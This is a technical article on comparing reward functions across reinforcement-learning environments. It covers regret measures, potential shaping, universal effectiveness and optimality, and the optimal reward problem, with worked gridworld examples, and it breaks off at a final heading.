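# Comparing Reward Functions Across Environments: Universal Effectiveness, Universal Optimality and How to Test for Them

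## Rewards, environments and the limits of testing in one place

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything that can happen. This rule is easy to write for a board game, where a win can earn one point and everything else zero, but hard to write for driving a car or managing a patient's insulin. For these harder tasks, engineers either design a reward by hand or train a model to infer one from expert demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Either way, the result is a candidate reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which would express exactly what people want from the agent. Researchers compare reward functions to find out how far such a stand-in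 can be trusted, and in particular whether a reward that led to good behaviour where engineers tested it will do so elsewhere.

### The Markov decision process

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of an agent that makes one decision after another. It has six parts:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s;
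- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each state;
- a reward function R(s, a, s'), the number the agent receives for going from s to s' by action a;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the word "environment" for an MDP without its reward function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, also separate the reward from the environment. Their environments share the same states, actions and discount factor, and differ only in the transition function, the starting distribution or both. The same reward can therefore be used in many environments. For example,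 a reward of minus one for entering a fire can apply under any floor plan.

A gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time, shows the parts in miniature. Abel and colleagues use a well-known one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, four squares wide and three high, with one wall, one fire and one goal. It can look like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
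|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | | | | goal |
| **Row 2** | | wall | | fire |
| **Row 1** | start | | | |

The states are the eleven squares other than the wall, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Moves are deterministic, and a move into the wall or off the board leaves the agent where it is. Let the true reward be +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the fire and 0 for every other move, with γ = 0.9. The goal and the fire are terminal states. An agent in a terminal state stays there forever and earns nothing more, which is the convention used in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023).

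### Policies, returns and regret

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a single run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step that came before it. The expected return J(π) is the average return over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the transitions. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and there may be several. In the grid, the shortest route to the goal takes five moves, so the agent's reward of 1 is multiplied by 0.9 four times, giving 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. Two routes achieve this, one up the left side and along the top, the other along the bottom and up the third column.

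A reward and an environment together rank all policies by expected return. This ranking, called the policy ordering, holds more information than the optimal policies alone. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with their grid. Describing the task only as reaching the goal quickly does not distinguish between two suboptimal agents, one that walks straight into the fire and one that never leaves the start, although only the first does harm.

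Regret measures such shortfalls as the true return an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one in that environment. Its size depends on the units of the reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a policy with a regret of 1 under a reward R and 10 under 10R, although the behaviour is the same. Dividing regret by the best attainable return removes this dependence, but the result still changes when a constant is added to the reward. In the grid, an agent that stands still loses 100% of the best return. Adding 1 to the reward for every step, including the endless steps after the agent has reached a terminal square, raises every return by 10 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the same loss is then only 6% of the best return.

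Normalised regret avoids both problems by dividing by the gap between the best and the worst returns:

normalised regret of π = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

It is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst possible one. If all policies have the same return the gap is zero, nobody can do badly, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* sets the value to 0. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defend the same divisor on the ground that the loss matters relative to the reward that was there to be had. A small loss is a serious one when hardly more than that was at stake. For three policies in the grid the figures are these:

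| Policy | True return | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0.656 | 0.47 |
| Shortest route to the fire | −0.729 | 1.385 | 1 |

### Judging a reward by training an agent on it

The usual way to judge a candidate reward follows directly from these definitions. Researchers train an agent on the candidate, let it act, and score its behavior by the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is a run of a trained policy) and trace it to the earliest work on inferring rewards from demonstrations. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as widely adopted, and notes that researchers also record how often the agent succeeds at its task and how quickly it learns. The method requires a true reward, which is rarely available outside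 benchmarks, though Gleave and colleagues suggest that the makers of a benchmark can train a substitute on a large set of human data.

The score is attractive because it measures the behaviour that people care about. But that behaviour depends on both the reward and the training algorithm. Suppose the agent in the grid stands still, with a normalised regret of 0.47. The candidate reward may have left out the goal and only penalised the fire, making it optimal to stand still. Or the candidate may have been perfect, but the agent, wandering at random, never came across the goal during training. Both cases produce the same score. Gleave and colleagues call the second a false negative, because the reward matches what the user wants but the algorithm fails to optimise it.

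The confusion can also make a bad reward look good. Gleave and colleagues tested several methods in a simulated maze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. One method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from expert demonstrations and trains an agent at the same time. In one version, that agent scored −5.05 by the true reward, about the same as the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward itself. Fresh agents trained on the finished reward in the same maze averaged −30.7, so a test of the first agent alone would have missed the problem. The researchers think the learned reward was reasonable for the moves the first agent made but poor for the moves a beginner makes.

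Repeating the training and averaging the results removes luck, but an algorithm with a standing weakness may still fail on the same sound reward every time, and the repeated runs multiply the training time. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) trained and tested an agent five times for each candidate reward written by a language model, to separate the search for a good reward from the search for one good policy. On a toy task in which a point slides along a line, Gleave and colleagues needed 16 minutes to train a single policy, and estimated four hours for five rewards with three runs each.

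Outside simulation, time may not be the only obstacle to testing. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, observe that trial runs of experimental policies are often not an option in driving or medicine. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, evaluate a learned reward by how it ranks 500 sampled trajectories rather than by how an agent trained on it behaves. Their test cases include insulin dosing and highway driving.

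The other fault that Gleave and colleagues identify is that the score holds only for the test environment, and better training would not fix this. Suppose a learning algorithm has produced a candidate reward for the grid that correctly gives +1 for the goal but wrongly gives +0.5 for the fire. Under this candidate, the shortest route to the goal is worth 0.656 and the shortest route to the fire 0.365, so a well-trained agent goes to the goal and its normalised regret is 0. Starting the agent from other squares would not reveal the error either. Even from the corner directly below the fire, the goal four moves away is worth 0.729 and the fire one move away only 0.5.

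Suppose the passage between the top row and the goal is closed, so that an agent trying to pass through it stays where it is. The reward and starting square are unchanged. Under the true reward, the best possible return is now 0, which an agent gets by keeping out of the fire. Under the candidate reward, the fire is the only reachable square worth anything, so an agent trained in the closed grid takes the shortest route into it. Its normalised regret is 1, the worst possible, even though the candidate reward had a perfect test score. Gleave and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, and nobody notices the error until A is unavailable. They call this a false positive. Many rewards lead to the right behaviour in any one environment, but only a few of them match the user's preferences.

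The agent in the closed grid was trained from scratch, which matters because a policy can fail in a new environment for reasons unrelated to its reward. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, policies trained in the old maze ran straight into it, but agents trained in the new maze on the true reward earned −6.59, not far below the −5.19 earned in the old one. The true reward therefore still worked for training in the new maze. We cannot tell from a score in the old maze whether a candidate reward would too.

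### Comparing the numbers directly

Both faults arise because the score depends on how an agent behaves in a particular environment as well as on the reward. One could instead compare the values of the two reward functions directly, without an agent. The simplest measure is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum, over all transitions, of the squared difference between the two rewards.

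In the grid only three possible moves carry a reward, one into the goal and two into the fire. Call the true reward R. The L2 distance between R and 100R over the possible moves is 99 × √3, or about 171, but scaling R by 100 scales every return by 100, so the policy ordering and the optimal policies stay the same. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only about 0.035, but these two rewards order the policies in opposite ways. Under −0.01R, the best policy is the shortest route into the fire. An engineer who used L2 distance to choose a substitute for R would prefer −0.01R to 100R, because −0.01R is less than 2 away from R. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues state the general result that rewards with the same policy ordering can be arbitrarily far apart and rewards with opposite orderings can be arbitrarily close.

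Dividing each reward by its overall size before comparing would fix these two cases, but rewards can also differ harmlessly in ways other than scale. Suppose a designer adds 9 to the agent's reward for entering the square above the start, subtracts 10 for leaving it, and subtracts 1 for each turn spent waiting there. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 10 one step later is equivalent to subtracting 9 now, and the changes cancel on every route. No policy's return changes, though the table of rewards looks quite different. This kind of addition is called potential shaping.

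Checking the numbers only on recorded data can miss errors. If every recorded walk through the grid avoids the fire, the candidate that gives +0.5 for the fire agrees with the true reward on every recorded step. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on data like its own, while optimising the reward changes which transitions occur. An agent in training heads for high-reward squares, which may be missing from the records.

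*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which introduces a series of posts on the theory of learned rewards, says that a better distance would be small if and only if the two rewards are similar in some relevant sense. In a single environment, two rewards can naturally be called equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. STARC, the family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose, uses this idea to compare rewards in one environment at a time, whereas EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, ignores the transition function and the starting distribution. But the candidate that rewards the fire has the same optimal policies as the true reward in the open grid, while in the closed grid its best policy is the worst one under the true reward. This example raises the question of how to compare two rewards when the environment is not fixed.

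## Good behaviour everywhere and optimal behaviour everywhere

The candidate that rewarded entering the fire led to perfect behaviour in the open grid and the worst possible behaviour in the closed one. Anyone who claims that a candidate can replace the true reward must therefore specify the environments where this holds and how well the resulting agent must behave there. The set of these environments is called the environment class.

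Write R for the true reward and R̂ for the candidate. There are two natural standards, one tolerant and one exact:

- R̂ is universally effective at tolerance δ if, in every environment of the class, every policy that is optimal for R̂ has a regret of at most δ.
- R̂ is universally optimal if, in every environment of the class, every policy that is optimal for R̂ is also optimal for R. The strong form adds the converse, that every policy optimal for R is optimal for R̂, so the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies.

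These names are descriptive labels, not established terms. The closest published definition is in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), which calls a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of transition functions if its optimal policy loses at most ε of the true return under each of them, and exactly transferable if ε is zero. Other work on learned rewards uses the word "disentangled" for a similar property. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn the definition into a score, the reward's largest loss over a set of environments, and look for the reward that minimises it. That largest loss is the lowest tolerance at which the reward is universally effective.

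Both standards require one reward to work in all the environments, which is much harder than finding a suitable reward for each environment separately. The best policy may still differ between environments. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes instead that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in all training and test tasks. The two grids would fail that requirement if the agent could not see whether the passage was open, because the same first steps along the top row lead to the goal in one grid and to a dead end in the other. The true reward would still be universally optimal across both, since an agent that optimises it in each grid does as well as possible there.

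### How the two standards are related

A policy has zero regret exactly when it is optimal for the true reward, so universal effectiveness at tolerance zero is the same as the weak form of universal optimality. This also holds for normalised regret.

Some candidates pass the weak form but fail the strong form. In the open grid, two shortest routes to the goal are equally good, one up the left side and one along the bottom. Suppose a candidate copies the true reward but adds 0.01 for moving up from the start. Only the left route is optimal under this candidate. An agent trained on it still reaches the goal in five moves and loses no true reward, so the candidate passes the weak test in this grid. It fails the strong test because the bottom route is also optimal under the true reward.

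A bonus that only breaks a tie in one environment can cause an error in another. Suppose moving up from the start now carries a 0.5% risk of landing in the fire. Under the true reward, the bottom route is worth 0.656 and the top route 0.648, but the candidate's bonus of 0.01 outweighs the difference, so the agent goes up. With this environment in the class, the candidate is no longer universally optimal, even in the weak sense. It is still universally effective at a tolerance of 0.01 over the two environments, because the agent's regret is only about 0.008.

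Exact ties for the best policy are common in regular grids but rare in environments generally. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) represents complete ignorance of the environment by a uniform probability density over all possible transition probabilities. If a reward depends only on the state and is not constant, such a tie has probability zero under such a density. Many researchers remove ties by changing the objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, add a term to the return that favours randomness in the agent's choices. Each environment then has exactly one optimal policy, so the weak and strong forms coincide.

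Even the strong form concerns only which policies are optimal, not how the other policies are ranked. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes rewards that have the same optimal policies in a given environment from rewards that order all policies the same way. The same ordering implies the same optimal policies, but not the reverse. In the open grid, the candidate that gives +0.5 for the fire has the right optimal policies, yet it ranks walking into the fire above standing still. An agent that optimises perfectly never acts on that mistake as long as it can reach the goal.

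### Three outcomes and one choice

The difference between the standards is easiest to see when the agent makes a single choice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, and scores a policy by its expected reward over those outcomes. Let there be three outcomes with these values:

| | A | B | C |
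|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Candidate reward** | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The candidate has one fault, which is that it swaps the values of A and B. An environment determines what each action leads to. If there are fewer options than actions, several actions lead to the same result. When every action has a certain outcome, only four environments involve a real choice:

| Outcomes on offer | Agent's choice under the candidate | Regret | Normalised regret |
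|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | B | 0.1 | 1 |

The regret never exceeds 0.1, so the candidate is universally effective over this class at tolerance 0.1. It is not universally optimal, because the agent picks B when it could pick A.

The loss can grow when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose one action leads to A for certain and the other leads to B with probability 90% and C with probability 10%. Both are worth 0.9 under the candidate, so an agent that optimises it may choose either. Their true values are 1 and 0.81, so choosing the gamble loses 0.19. The loss doesn't depend on the tie, because if the chance of B rises to 91%, the gamble is strictly better under the candidate and still loses 0.181.

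No pair of lotteries gives a loss above 0.19. Let a and b be the amounts by which A and B are more probable under the option the agent rejects than under the one it takes. The true loss is a + 0.9b. The agent rejects an option only if the candidate assigns it no higher value than the option taken, so 0.9a + b ≤ 0, or b ≤ −0.9a. The loss is then at most a − 0.81a = 0.19a, and a cannot exceed 1. Allowing every lottery therefore nearly doubles the tolerance the candidate needs, even though its values for the outcomes are unchanged.

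### A bound for rewards that are numerically close

A similar argument works for any pair of rewards. Suppose the candidate and the true reward never differ by more than ε on any transition. Over an endless run, the difference in return is then at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). Let J be the true return, Ĵ the return under the candidate, π* a policy optimal for the true reward and π̂ one optimal for the candidate. Then

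J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps replace one reward with the other, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the candidate. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The derivation does not depend on the transition function or the starting distribution, so the candidate is universally effective at this tolerance over all environments with the same discount factor.

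In the example with A, B and C, ε is 0.1 and the agent acts only once, so the bound is 2ε = 0.2, just above the worst loss of 0.19. For an agent that acts forever with γ = 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of 2. The loss can reach this bound if two options are truly worth 1 and 0.8 at every step and the candidate gives 0.9 to both. An agent that always takes the worse option then loses 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 2.

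But a small regret bound means little when the true rewards are also small. For example, the true reward in the open grid could be 0.01R and the candidate −0.01R, which sends the agent straight into the fire. The two rewards differ by at most 0.02, so the regret cannot exceed 0.4. However, the best and worst true returns are less than 0.014 apart, so any policy would satisfy this bound, and the candidate still counts as universally effective at a tolerance of 0.4.

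### Why the measure of regret matters

Normalised regret reveals this case because the agent in the fire scores 1. It also changes how we judge the candidate that swaps A and B. If A and B are the only available outcomes, the agent chooses B, the worse one, and its normalised regret is 1 even though it loses only 0.1. A more accurate candidate would do no better unless it ranked A above B. If it assigned 0.95 to A and 0.951 to B, the agent would still choose B and have a normalised regret of 1.

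Normalised regret is all-or-nothing in a large enough class of one-choice environments. Suppose that in some environment an option is optimal under the candidate reward function but not under the true one. We can build a second environment with only this option and a truly better one. The first option still has at least as high a reward under the candidate, so the agent may take it, which gives a normalised regret of 1. If the class includes every such two-option environment, a candidate is either universally optimal in the weak form or has a normalised regret of 1 in some environment, so it makes no difference whether the tolerance is 0.01 or 0.99.

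Skalse and colleagues raise the same issue in their criticism of EPIC. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits the absolute loss in every environment, after accounting for the size of the true reward, but it does not limit the normalised regret.

The appropriate measure depends on what a unit of reward means. Suppose A is a full recovery, B a recovery with a small scar and C the death of the patient. A doctor who compares treatments across a whole hospital may accept a candidate that sometimes causes a scar but never chooses death over recovery. Absolute regret reflects that judgement. In a clinic where nobody's life is at risk and every choice is between A and B, the same candidate picks the worse treatment every time, so tossing a coin would be better. Normalised regret reflects how badly the candidate performs in that clinic.

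A compromise is to exclude environments where the best and worst true returns are close together. If they are at least 0.5 apart in every remaining environment, the candidate's normalised regret is at most 0.19/0.5 = 0.38, even with lotteries. The result depends on the minimum gap and the tolerance, so anyone who restricts the class this way should state both.

### Constant rewards and small classes

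A candidate that gives zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the worst. With A and C on offer, taking C is as good as taking A under this candidate, so the regret can be 1. The candidate therefore fails both standards in any class where this choice occurs, because the definitions cover every policy that is optimal for it. If they required only at least one of those policies to be good, the all-zero reward would pass in every environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. A constant reward fits any expert perfectly, because it makes whatever the expert did optimal.

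Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a more lenient way to handle ties, which is to average the true return over all policies that are optimal for the candidate. Averaging over the two deterministic choices, A and C, would give the all-zero reward a score of 0.5, which does not show that the agent could end up with C. They do not use this measure for their own tasks, where finding an optimal policy is intractable.

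*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers another kind of uninformative reward, a neural network with random initial weights and no training on human feedback. It contains no information about what people want, but it generally gives some outcomes higher values than others, so an agent that optimises it pursues an essentially arbitrary objective. An agent with an all-zero reward has no objective, and its behaviour depends entirely on how its algorithm breaks ties.

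The strong form is symmetric by definition, but exchanging the two rewards shows that the weak form is not. If the true reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every candidate is universally optimal in the weak form. The candidate that assigns different values to A, B and C fails the strong form, because some policies that are optimal under the true reward are not optimal under the candidate.

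Whether a candidate passes also depends on the class of environments. Removing environments from the class can never make a passing candidate fail. If A and B are never available together, the candidate that swaps them is universally optimal, even in the strong form.

In a small enough class of environments, even the negative of the true reward can pass. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Whatever the agent does, it goes to state 0 with probability 75%. All policies are therefore equally good under either reward, so both rewards have the same optimal policies. In another of their environments, the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave it, and from state 0 it always returns to state 1. An agent that maximises the negated reward leaves whenever it can. With γ = 0.9, an equal chance of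 starting in either state and no bonus for randomness, its true return is 5, compared with 9.5 for an agent that stays. Since 5 is also the lowest possible return, the normalised regret is 1.

In practice, the class often consists of the conditions that researchers can set up. Villin and colleagues' examples are the mass and friction of objects that a robot handles, and the road conditions in a driving simulator. Their method chooses the conditions under which an expert should demonstrate a task. They prove that the largest loss over the available conditions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations. For conditions outside that set, the guarantee includes an extra error that more demonstrations cannot remove, so a reward that is almost perfect over the whole test class may still be faulty elsewhere.

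### Learners that fall short of the optimum

So far the agent has always found a policy that is optimal for its reward. Real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, so "policies optimised for the candidate" has to mean the policies that a particular learning algorithm produces. Universal effectiveness then depends on the learner as well as on the reward and the class, while universal optimality remains a relation between two rewards. The two standards are no longer linked, and even the true reward can be ineffective.

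In one example, an agent must make 20 correct moves in a row to complete a chain. At each point it has two actions, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each attempt ends after 20 moves. The true reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, because the agent gets 1 for completing the chain and 0 otherwise. An agent that begins by acting at random completes an attempt with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In 10,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of ever seeing the reward, and until then it gets the same reward for right and wrong moves. If the designer uses potential shaping, with Φ equal to the best return attainable from each state, every right move earns 0 and every wrong one a penalty, so the agent gets useful feedback from its first attempt. Both rewards are universally optimal, but only the shaped one is likely to be effective for this learner.

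Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make the learner part of the problem. Their optimal reward problem starts with an agent, a probability distribution over environments, a set of possible rewards and a measure of success, which they call fitness. The agent lives through one lifetime in each sampled environment, learning from the reward it has been given, and the fitness function scores everything it does. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average fitness:

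r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the agent's history in a randomly drawn environment when it learns from r

The fitness function replaces the true reward, and the reward r is judged only by the behaviour it produces. The options always include a direct translation of fitness into reward, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that translation on average. Unlike universal effectiveness, this criterion allows a failure in one environment if gains elsewhere make up for it. It also counts what the agent loses while learning.

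Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restates the problem for engineers and distinguishes the designer's reward, which scores the agent, from the agent's reward, which guides it. Giving the agent a different reward from the designer's helps only by making up for the agent's limits. An agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward, because the designer's reward already leads it to the best possible behaviour.

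An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how large the benefit can be. A simulated bird lives in a three-by-three grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It builds a model of its surroundings from experience and, at every step, works out the best policy according to that model. But the model uses only the current observation, so it does not keep track of which corridors the bird has already checked.

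The researchers tested rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently from the same state. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments, which differed in the sequence of worm locations:

| Agent's reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Zero reward (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
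| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the true reward, the bird typically ate one worm and then got stuck. Its model predicted more food where it had found food before, but the next worm was in another corridor and stayed there until eaten. Random wandering worked better, and the best reward made the bird search the corridors systematically. Sorg also tested a more capable agent that kept track of the places it had searched, and for this agent the true reward was adequate. Over 200,000 steps, it ate 0.115 worms per step with the true reward, while the bird, a more limited agent, ate 0.075 with the best reward found and almost none with the true one.

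Potential shaping solves the problem of the chain but would not help the bird, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, including the mistaken one in the bird's model. The bird already follows the best policy for that model, and it needs a different one. Singh and colleagues conclude that only a reward that changes behaviour permanently can help such an agent. The reward they found does not fit the form R(s, a, s′) used in a standard Markov decision process, because it depends on when the bird last took each action.

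A different reward can offset limited planning as well as hidden information. In another of Sorg's experiments, the bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and eight steps were enough to reach food from anywhere. Changing the reward brought no improvement when the bird did no planning or planned eight or more steps ahead. In between, rewarding neglected actions helped, in some cases as much as planning two or more extra steps would have.

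A reward that compensates for a learner's weakness may also work in more than one environment. Sorg built one grid with a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart, and another with a fan that blew the agent away from the food. The agent's model was wrong about both. For each grid, Sorg searched for the best reward among those that combined eating, the accuracy of the model's predictions and the novelty of actions. In both cases, the best reward penalised visits to places where the model predicted badly. The reward found for the dark room yielded 0.078 worms per step in the windy grid, compared with 0.081 for the reward found there and 0.034 for the true reward. The same remedy worked for the same kind of weakness in both grids, though two small grids are limited evidence.

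Current work on robot control also defines a good reward in terms of the learner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, use a language model to write rewards from reusable parts, and judge each reward by the policy that a given algorithm learns from it. Across seven tasks, most of them involving simulated walking robots or robot hands, their rewards average 3.29 on a scale where agents trained on a sparse reward score 0 and agents trained on a reward written by human experts score 1. Each task has its own training environment, so the result shows that a detailed reward can help a learner, but it doesn't show that the reward would work elsewhere.

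Helping a limited learner can even require a reward that reverses the designer's preferences. In Sorg's fishing experiment, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish worth 1 each. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it has too little time left to profit from the skill, and the best reward found penalises eating fish and rewards eating worms. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward does the opposite. An agent that optimised the first reward perfectly would never fish, however long it lived. The best reward for a slow learner with a short life can therefore be a poor one for a learner that is faster or has more time.

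## When two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment

Whether a candidate is universally optimal depends only on the two rewards and the environment class, not on the learner. For a fixed set of states and actions and a fixed discount factor γ below 1, the widest class contains every transition function and every starting distribution. Some pairs of different rewards have the same optimal policies in all of these environments. The best-known pairs come from multiplying a reward by a positive number or from potential shaping. Other pairs also exist, and no complete description of them seems to exist yet.

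### Scaling and potential shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, as in going from R to 100R, multiplies every return by the same constant, so the policy ordering and the normalised regret stay the same in every environment.

Potential shaping needs a short proof. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

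Over a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a physical force such as gravity, where the energy needed for a trip depends only on where it starts and ends. In an endless run, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀).

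The expected return of every policy therefore falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. The policy ordering, regret and normalised regret stay the same. The cancellation does not depend on the transition function, so this holds in every environment. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. For example, with γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds −9 + 10 = 1 to the reward at each step.

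The guarantee depends on the agent losing the added reward when it returns to where it started. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Under potential shaping without discounting, the penalty for riding away equals the reward for riding back, so a full circle adds no net reward.

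The end of a run can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a designer of the grid with the goal and the fire gives the fire a potential of 2. Shaping then adds 1.8 for entering the fire and −0.2 for each later step spent there, and the discounted sum of the later amounts cancels the 1.8. If the program stops the run as soon as the agent enters the fire, the agent never receives the later negative rewards, so entering the fire earns 0.8 instead of −1. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by requiring the potential to be zero in all terminal states.

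The original result also requires the potential to stay fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many current systems revise their guidance as the agent learns. The sum still cancels if each step adds γ times the next state's potential at the next moment and subtracts the present state's potential at the present moment. A designer who changes the potential without following this rule loses the guarantee.

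### What the 1999 theorem proves

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping and proved a theorem in two directions. Let F(s, a, s′) be any function added to a reward.

- If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every reward R and every transition function.
- If F does not have this form, then there are a reward R and a transition function for which adding F changes the optimal policies.

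Adding F to the zero reward shows roughly why the second half is true. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so if adding F doesn't change the optimal policies, every policy must also be optimal under F alone, in every environment. Any two endless runs from the same state s must then earn the same total under F, because otherwise some environment would let the agent choose the better one. If G(s) is this shared total, the first step of a run gives G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′), which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = −G.

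The original proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, which in a grid includes jumps between opposite corners. Jenner and colleagues prove the same result when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, provided that whenever two different states can follow the current one, one action could lead to the first and a different action to the second. So even if the designer knows that the agent lives in a grid and is unsure only about the walls or the noise in its movements, potential shaping is still the only addition that is safe for every reward.

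The words "for every reward" matter when we compare one candidate reward with one true reward. R and 2R agree in every environment, even though their difference, R, is generally not potential shaping. By the theorem, adding R must then do harm for some reward. One such reward is −0.5R, because adding R gives 0.5R, which reverses every preference. The theorem identifies which additions are safe whatever the original reward was, but it does not settle which pairs of rewards agree.

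### Agreement in a single environment

For one fixed environment we have a complete answer, but it involves a third kind of change called S′-redistribution, which alters how the reward depends on the next state. It keeps the expected reward for every state and action the same, so no policy's expected return changes. For example, if an action leads to two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 for one room and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 0.5 for both. Transitions with probability zero can have any reward. In the closed grid, where no move leads into the goal, the reward for entering the goal could be −1000 without affecting the policy ordering.

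*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards order all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. (If the agent can never reach some states, rewards there can also vary freely.)

It is easy to see that these changes preserve the ordering. To see why nothing else does, write the expected return as a sum over transitions:

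J(π) = Σ n_π(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′)

Here n_π is the expected number of times that policy π makes the transition, with later occurrences discounted. Averaging the counts of two policies gives the counts of some third policy. Because of this, two sums of this form can rank all policies alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So for some positive c, R̂ − cR must give every policy the same return, and only potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce such a difference.

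Two rewards need less in common if only their optimal policies have to match. The condition in the same paper, which Skalse and colleagues also prove, is that there is a function ψ of states for which

E[R̂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly when action a is optimal under R. The function ψ turns out to be the best return attainable under R̂ from each state. A candidate can thus make a bad action as bad as it likes, or improve it up to the point where it would tie with a good one. In the open grid, the reward for entering the fire can have any value below 0.729, the value of heading for the goal from the corner below the fire, without changing which actions are optimal in any square.

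### Two rewards that agree everywhere by a different route

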